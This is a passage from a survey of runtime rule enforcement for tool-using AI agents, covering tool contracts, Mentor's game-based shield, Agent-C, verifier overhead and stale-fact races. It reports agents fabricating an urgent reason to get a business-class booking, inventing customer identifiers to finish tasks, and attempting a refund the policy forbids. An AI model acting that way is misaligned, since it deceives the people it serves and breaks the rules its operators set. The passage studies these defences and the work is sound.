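The labels would not help with `delete_file` either, because they describe kinds of tools and data, not particular files. MCP itself may provide something closer to what is needed. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group in April 2026 to study several draft proposals, including labels for trust and sensitivity and a "preflight" check before a call. The group is also considering hints that can change from one call to the next, so that deleting `*.txt` could carry a stronger warning than deleting `foo.txt`.

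### Writing contracts by hand or with a model

A contract can describe the effects of a particular call, but someone has to write it. The one for `delete_file` takes only two lines, yet its author has to know exactly how the tool interprets patterns and whether it searches subfolders. A server's tools may also change, which can make their existing contracts wrong. A company can write and maintain contracts for a few dozen tools of its own, but the official MCP registry lists tens of thousands of servers.

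A language model could write the contracts instead. The study by Yao and colleagues gives some idea of how well models read tool code, although the models had to produce much less than a contract. Two models from different companies labelled 366 tools and agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 89% of them. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools and were sure about 56. Their joint judgement matched the models' final label for 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models were too cautious, labelling an action destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless.

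That is encouraging for simple labels, but a full contract has many more details to get wrong. The models in this study could also read the source code, which a company may not publish if it runs its tools on its own servers.

A small error in a tool's contract can reverse the verdict on a plan. Suppose a model writes a contract from the description "Deletes the file with the given name", and in that contract `delete_file` removes only the file with that exact name. A user has two files, draft1.txt and a later download that the browser named draft[1].txt, and asks the agent to delete the download. The agent plans `delete_file("draft[1].txt")`. Under the contract, this call deletes the download and nothing else, so the plan passes with both frame conditions in place.

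But the real tool treats its input as a pattern, in which [1] normally means "the character 1", so the call deletes the wrong file, draft1.txt, and keeps the download. The proof is correct only for the tool described in the contract.

A contract that guarantees too little is safer than one that guarantees too much. If the contract for `delete_file` allowed the call to delete any file whose name starts with "draft", the checker would reject the plan. The agent would need a different plan, perhaps one that renames the download first, but the user would lose no files.

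### Assuming that an unknown tool can do anything

The most cautious model assumes that a tool without a contract can have any effect. Suppose the agent calls a weather service after deleting foo.txt and bar.txt. If the service has no contract, the model includes runs in which the service deletes notes.txt, so the plan fails its frame condition. The plan would also fail a rule against sending private data out. A plan that contains such a call will fail almost any rule that forbids something, even if the tool is actually harmless.

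An application can ask the user for approval instead of rejecting the plan. Yao and colleagues paired each of 25 popular open-source applications that connect to MCP servers with the destructive tools in their sample. With default settings, 60.7% of the pairs would let the tool run without approval. If every application asked before using any tool that lacked a hint marking it as safe, the share would fall to 5.4%.

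However, the application would also ask the user more often. For harmless tools that the automatic filter had flagged, the share of pairs in which it asks would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Meijer and Doshi et al. both point out that people who get too many such questions start to approve them without reading. Some of the theoretical gain would therefore be lost in practice.

Sandboxing limits what a tool can do, so the checker has fewer possible effects to allow for when it assumes the worst. If the weather service runs without access to the user's files, the checker can assume that notes.txt survives the call, even if the service's description is false. Similarly, if the operating system lets `delete_file` remove only foo.txt and bar.txt, the `*.txt` call can't delete any other files. Someone still has to work out from the user's request which files the agent may delete, and the guarantee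 then depends on the sandbox working correctly.

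## A travel-booking manual whose rules depend on tool results

Even a perfect contract doesn't tell a checker what a tool will return on a given day. Some rules depend on exactly that, and most agents choose each call only after reading the last result, so they have no complete plan to check. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *Mentor*, describe a runtime check for such agents. Their main example is a company manual for booking business trips, with three rules:

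- **P1:** Check the distance before any booking.
- **P2:** Don't book a flight on a route under 500 km.
- **P3:** Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The agent tries to book twice without checking the distance, and Mentor blocks both attempts. The agent then checks the distance, gets 700 km, and tries to book a business-class flight, which Mentor also blocks. When the agent books economy, Mentor allows it.

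### What a check beforehand can settle

| Rule | Known before the first call | Known only later |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Whether the plan checks the distance before it books | Whether the distance tool gives an answer |
| P2 | Whether the plan treats short and long routes differently | The distance |
| P3 | Whether the employee gave an urgent reason | Whether an economy seat is available |

A plan can handle unknown values by branching. For example, it can check the distance, then book a train if the result is below 500 km and a flight otherwise. A checker that keeps the branch conditions, like the one He and colleagues use, can prove that this plan obeys P2 without knowing the distance, but it can't approve a plan that commits to a flight from the start.

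The difficulty is that somebody has to foresee every branch. The flight may sell out, the train may not run that day, or the distance tool may return a sentence that no condition in the plan can handle. An agent that works call by call only has to deal with the results it gets.

### The manual as a game

Mentor first translates the manual into LTL formulas over finite runs, plus separate conditions on the arguments of calls. With shorter names, the formulas for P1, P2 and the employee's request are:

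¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance

G(distance_small → G ¬book_flight)

F(train_confirmed ∨ flight_confirmed)

Mentor can evaluate `book_flight` before the call runs, because `book_flight` depends only on what the agent proposes. It can evaluate `flight_confirmed` only afterwards, because that depends on the airline's response. Each route has its own copy of the formulas, so checking Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. CaMeLoT's approval rule didn't link the approval to the action in this way.

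With no plan to check, Mentor builds a graph of a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a call, the environment chooses the result, and each position in the graph records what the rules still require. An algorithm then marks the calls at each of the agent's positions. In this table, `done` is the call that ends the task:

| Position | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
|---|---|---|
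| Start | `book_train`, `book_flight`, `done` | `check_distance` |
| Route under 500 km, nothing booked | `book_flight`, `done` | `book_train` |
| Longer route, nothing booked | `done` | `book_train`, `book_flight` |
| Longer route, booking confirmed | none of these | `done` |

An unsafe call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. A progressing call helps fulfil an open duty, such as making the booking. The agent may also make calls that are neither, such as checking the distance again.

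Because the agent finishes by calling `done`, Mentor can also enforce rules that require an action, by blocking that call while the booking is still due. It stops after a fixed number of calls (25 in one benchmark), so the booking isn't guaranteed.

Anand and colleagues consider a tool call safe if there is still some compliant way to finish. This is a fairly weak requirement, but they could hardly require more, because an airline can reject every booking. By this definition, charging a card before booking a flight is safe, since the booking may succeed. A model checker would reject that plan because both the booking and the refund may fail.

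The printed formulas also allow a flight on a 300 km route if the distance tool returns an error, because the agent has then called `check_distance` and `distance_small` is false. The rule ¬book_flight W distance_large would prevent this by requiring a result that shows the route is long enough before the agent books a flight.

### Arguments and free text

P3 concerns an argument, the travel class. Arguments can have far too many values for a finite graph, so Mentor checks them separately. The condition for P3 is

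class = business → business_allowed

where `business_allowed` depends on the request and the results so far. If a call fails the check, the solver Z3 looks for values that would pass. For the Toronto–Chicago trip, Mentor suggests the same flight in economy class.

The employee's request and many tool results are in ordinary language, so a second language model, the labeller, turns them into data. It records the request as a non-urgent business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. For each free-text result, it picks one label, such as "500 km or more", from a short list, or none. Ordinary code makes all the decisions after that.

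The labeller takes the urgency from the employee's request. This matters because, in the experiments, unguarded agents often made up an urgent need after the booking tool rejected business class with a message that business class required one.

Mentor can deliver its decisions in two ways. The "prompt shield" returns a message that quotes the broken rule and suggests a call to make next. The "token shield" changes the probabilities the agent's model uses to pick its next token, making unsafe calls impossible or unlikely and calls that advance the task more likely. The token shield requires access to those probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't fully provide.

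The suggestions matter because a blocked agent often gets stuck. AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces rules at runtime, blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs of a similar task but didn't suggest an alternative. Five of the runs ended without a flight booked.

### Results with and without the shield

Anand and colleagues tested Mentor on eight domains from three benchmarks. They ran each task five times and counted it only if the agent completed it correctly and within the rules every time. These are the percentages for the prompt shield on MANTRA, a benchmark by the same four researchers:

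| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With Mentor | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (treating patients) | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so some of Haiku's gains could be due to chance. Weaker models often gained more. On banking tasks from another benchmark, AgentOrca, the small model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76%. Even with Mentor, GPT-5.4 mini failed at least one of its five attempts on 60% of the retail tasks.

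The main results leave out the third benchmark, SOP-Bench, because its scoring program ignores the arguments of tool calls. When an unshielded Qwen3 model did the benchmark's patient-registration tasks, 68% of the runs scored as successful had registered patients with data that didn't match the earlier lookups.

Mentor makes agents more consistent, but it doesn't always help them solve more tasks. In five of the eight combinations in the table, the share of tasks with at least one success in five attempts fell slightly. Mistakes in the formal rules could explain this, because a wrong rule blocks the right call in every run. Claude Opus 5 translated the manuals into these rules, and compliance dropped when weaker models did the translation.

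The labeller can do more damage. With Qwen3 as the agent on the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the share of tasks that succeeded in three out of three runs was:

| Labeller | Tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned for labelling | 68% |
| Five other open-weight models, not fine-tuned | 2–7% |

Without Mentor, Qwen3 succeeded in all five runs on 33% of these tasks, so a poor labeller is much worse than no shield. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeller made little difference. These figures show the effect of wrong labels but not how many there were. Labelling with GPT-4.1 cost at most 1.3 cents per task.

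Mentor checks only tool calls and can't detect false statements in an agent's messages to customers. Anand and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for tasks that require a conversation.

### Enforcing rules while the model writes the call

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, handles such conversations by checking each call while the language model is still writing it. Agent-C adds the unfinished call to the record of earlier ones, and a solver tests whether the extended record can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, Agent-C has the model generate that part again, with a penalty on the rejected version. For models such as GPT-5, whose token probabilities aren't all accessible, it discards the whole call and requests another.

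The rules can also look up current data. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, so the rule looks up how the customer paid for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the customer to a person.

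Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Here "conformance" measures how often the agent followed the policy, and "success" counts only tasks completed within it:

| Model | Conformance alone | With Agent-C | Success alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |

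The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C doesn't let through any call that breaks the formal rules. The success rates are more informative. They rose by a few points for these two models, and success on the shop tasks roughly doubled for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, from 25.5% to 53.3%.

### The "verifier tax"

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, got much worse results on τ-bench. They used two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In each setup, the same model also acted as the verifier, with a prompt that contained the policy. If the verifier rejected a call, the agent could revise it, but after three rejections the last version ran anyway. The verifier stopped up to 94% of the calls that broke the policy, yet few tasks ended both successfully and safely:

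| Model and domain | Safe successes, no verifier | With verifier | All successes, no verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The "tax" refers to token use, since agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one. The safe success rate (SSR) was already close to zero without the verifier, and adding it left the rate unchanged or raised it slightly. These figures don't support the finding that Dantas and colleagues list as "Enforcement reduces SSR".

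Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one case, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and the agent completed the task. Even with the verifier, nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes in the shop included a violation. That is hard to reconcile with the verifier stopping 94% of violations, unless that figure leaves out most of the invented identifiers.

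Several differences could explain why Agent-C did better. Its solver applies exact rules, such as the rule that the identified customer must own the order, while the verifier was a small language model judging its own calls. Agent-C keeps generating until it has a permitted call or reaches a retry limit, while the small models rarely recovered from a rejection. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also much stronger models, but model strength can't be the whole explanation because Qwen3-32B benefited too. The two studies define violations differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

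Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence with GRADE, a scale from medical research. The evidence for both the verifier tax and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance got the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. The evidence for the verifier tax comes from one study and the evidence for 100% conformance from two, all in narrow domains.

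### How many rules need a history

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that many rules can be enforced without temporal logic. They examined policies for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Only five of those 93 needed temporal logic or tracking of where data came from, and all five were in the medical policy, which language models had written for the study. Most of the others needed only a simple check before a tool call, such as whether the ticket belongs to the customer.

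Code couldn't enforce the remaining 33 requirements, which concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of questions in a conversation, or matters of judgement, such as whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation.

The checks that Hong and colleagues added made it impossible for the agent to break the enforceable rules. Without them, GPT-5 had broken at least one of these rules in 20% of the airline tasks. Its success rate on those tasks hardly changed (68% before, 70% after), while on the in-car tasks it rose from 59% to 72%.

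Temporal rules may be rare in this count partly because a tool can often check a fact itself. If an airline's cancellation tool looks up whether the customer has already flown, for example, He and colleagues' rule about the order of checking and cancelling becomes unnecessary. Similarly, `book_flight` could calculate the distance and refuse short routes, which would make P1 and P2 unnecessary for flights. This works only if the company can change its tools.

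### Facts that change after the check

A check inside the tool also uses current facts. The distance from Toronto to Chicago won't change before the booking, but the number of free seats may. Suppose an employee does have an urgent reason and a search finds no economy seat, but one becomes free before the agent books business class. Mentor would still allow the business-class booking because it relies on the recorded search result. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

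In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such problems in 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts as if it were still true. Three defences together lowered the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%, but merging two calls into one tool shortened the gap between them from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a browser agent whose user wants a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price on the page changes to $700 before the agent clicks. All ten agents they tested failed on at least one kind of page change. Their remedy is to check the page for changes just before each action and stop if any are found.

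Stopping after every change also stops many actions that are still fine. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this with 16 kinds of database operation, such as releasing a dataset that has passed validation. Just before the agent's write, another program made a change that was either harmless, such as a new audit note, or serious, such as a failed validation.

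A separate check before the write was useless against a change that came between the two. It led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same as no check at all. Three other guards prevented all the unsafe writes that the test covered, but at very different costs:

| Guard | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Trials completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Block if anything has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
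| Block if this record has a new version number | 80% | 38.1% |
| Test the safety condition as part of the write | 0% | 74.4% |

The last guard is clearly the best of the three, but someone has to list its conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on five hazards that those conditions didn't cover, and it missed all five.

An agent can have the right facts and still follow an outdated plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) reports on 30 workflows in which one agent acts on a plan it has taken over from another. In 28 of them, the plan was based on a requirement that had since changed. In 15 of those runs, the second agent had the new requirement but still took the wrong action from the old plan. In another test, the agent refreshed its information first and changed its action in 28 of 30 tasks. It completed none of them, because an auditor later in the workflow still had the old information.

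### Checking the plan, each call or a new plan

Checking a whole plan before running it is most useful when early steps are hard to undo. The drawbacks are that the agent must write out every branch in advance, the check may reject good plans, and the facts may change before the plan runs.

Checking each call before it runs works with any agent and uses real results. It can be fast if ordinary code does the checking. AgentSpec takes milliseconds per call, although Dantas and colleagues found that five of the six runtime systems they compared didn't measure the delay they add. The main drawback is that a check may block a call halfway through a task, and the agent may not find another way to finish.

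He and colleagues combine the two. Their system first verifies a branching plan, then shows the agent the remaining steps as results come in and checks every call it makes. If the system blocks a call, the agent can look for another branch in the plan. If full verification fails too many times, the agent uses the best partly verified plan, and the runtime check covers the rest. Across 207 tasks and four models, no run broke the formal rules, and success rates were 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

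Sometimes no branch fits, for example because both the train and the flight are full. The agent can then write a new plan and have it checked before continuing. The new check has to account for what the agent has already done, or it can miss an unfinished duty, as CaMeLoT would with a ticket that an earlier program left open.

Mentor's game graph records duties of this kind at each position, so a check of a new plan could start from there. But nobody seems to have measured how well such replanning works. In their 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues found no system that fully provides it.
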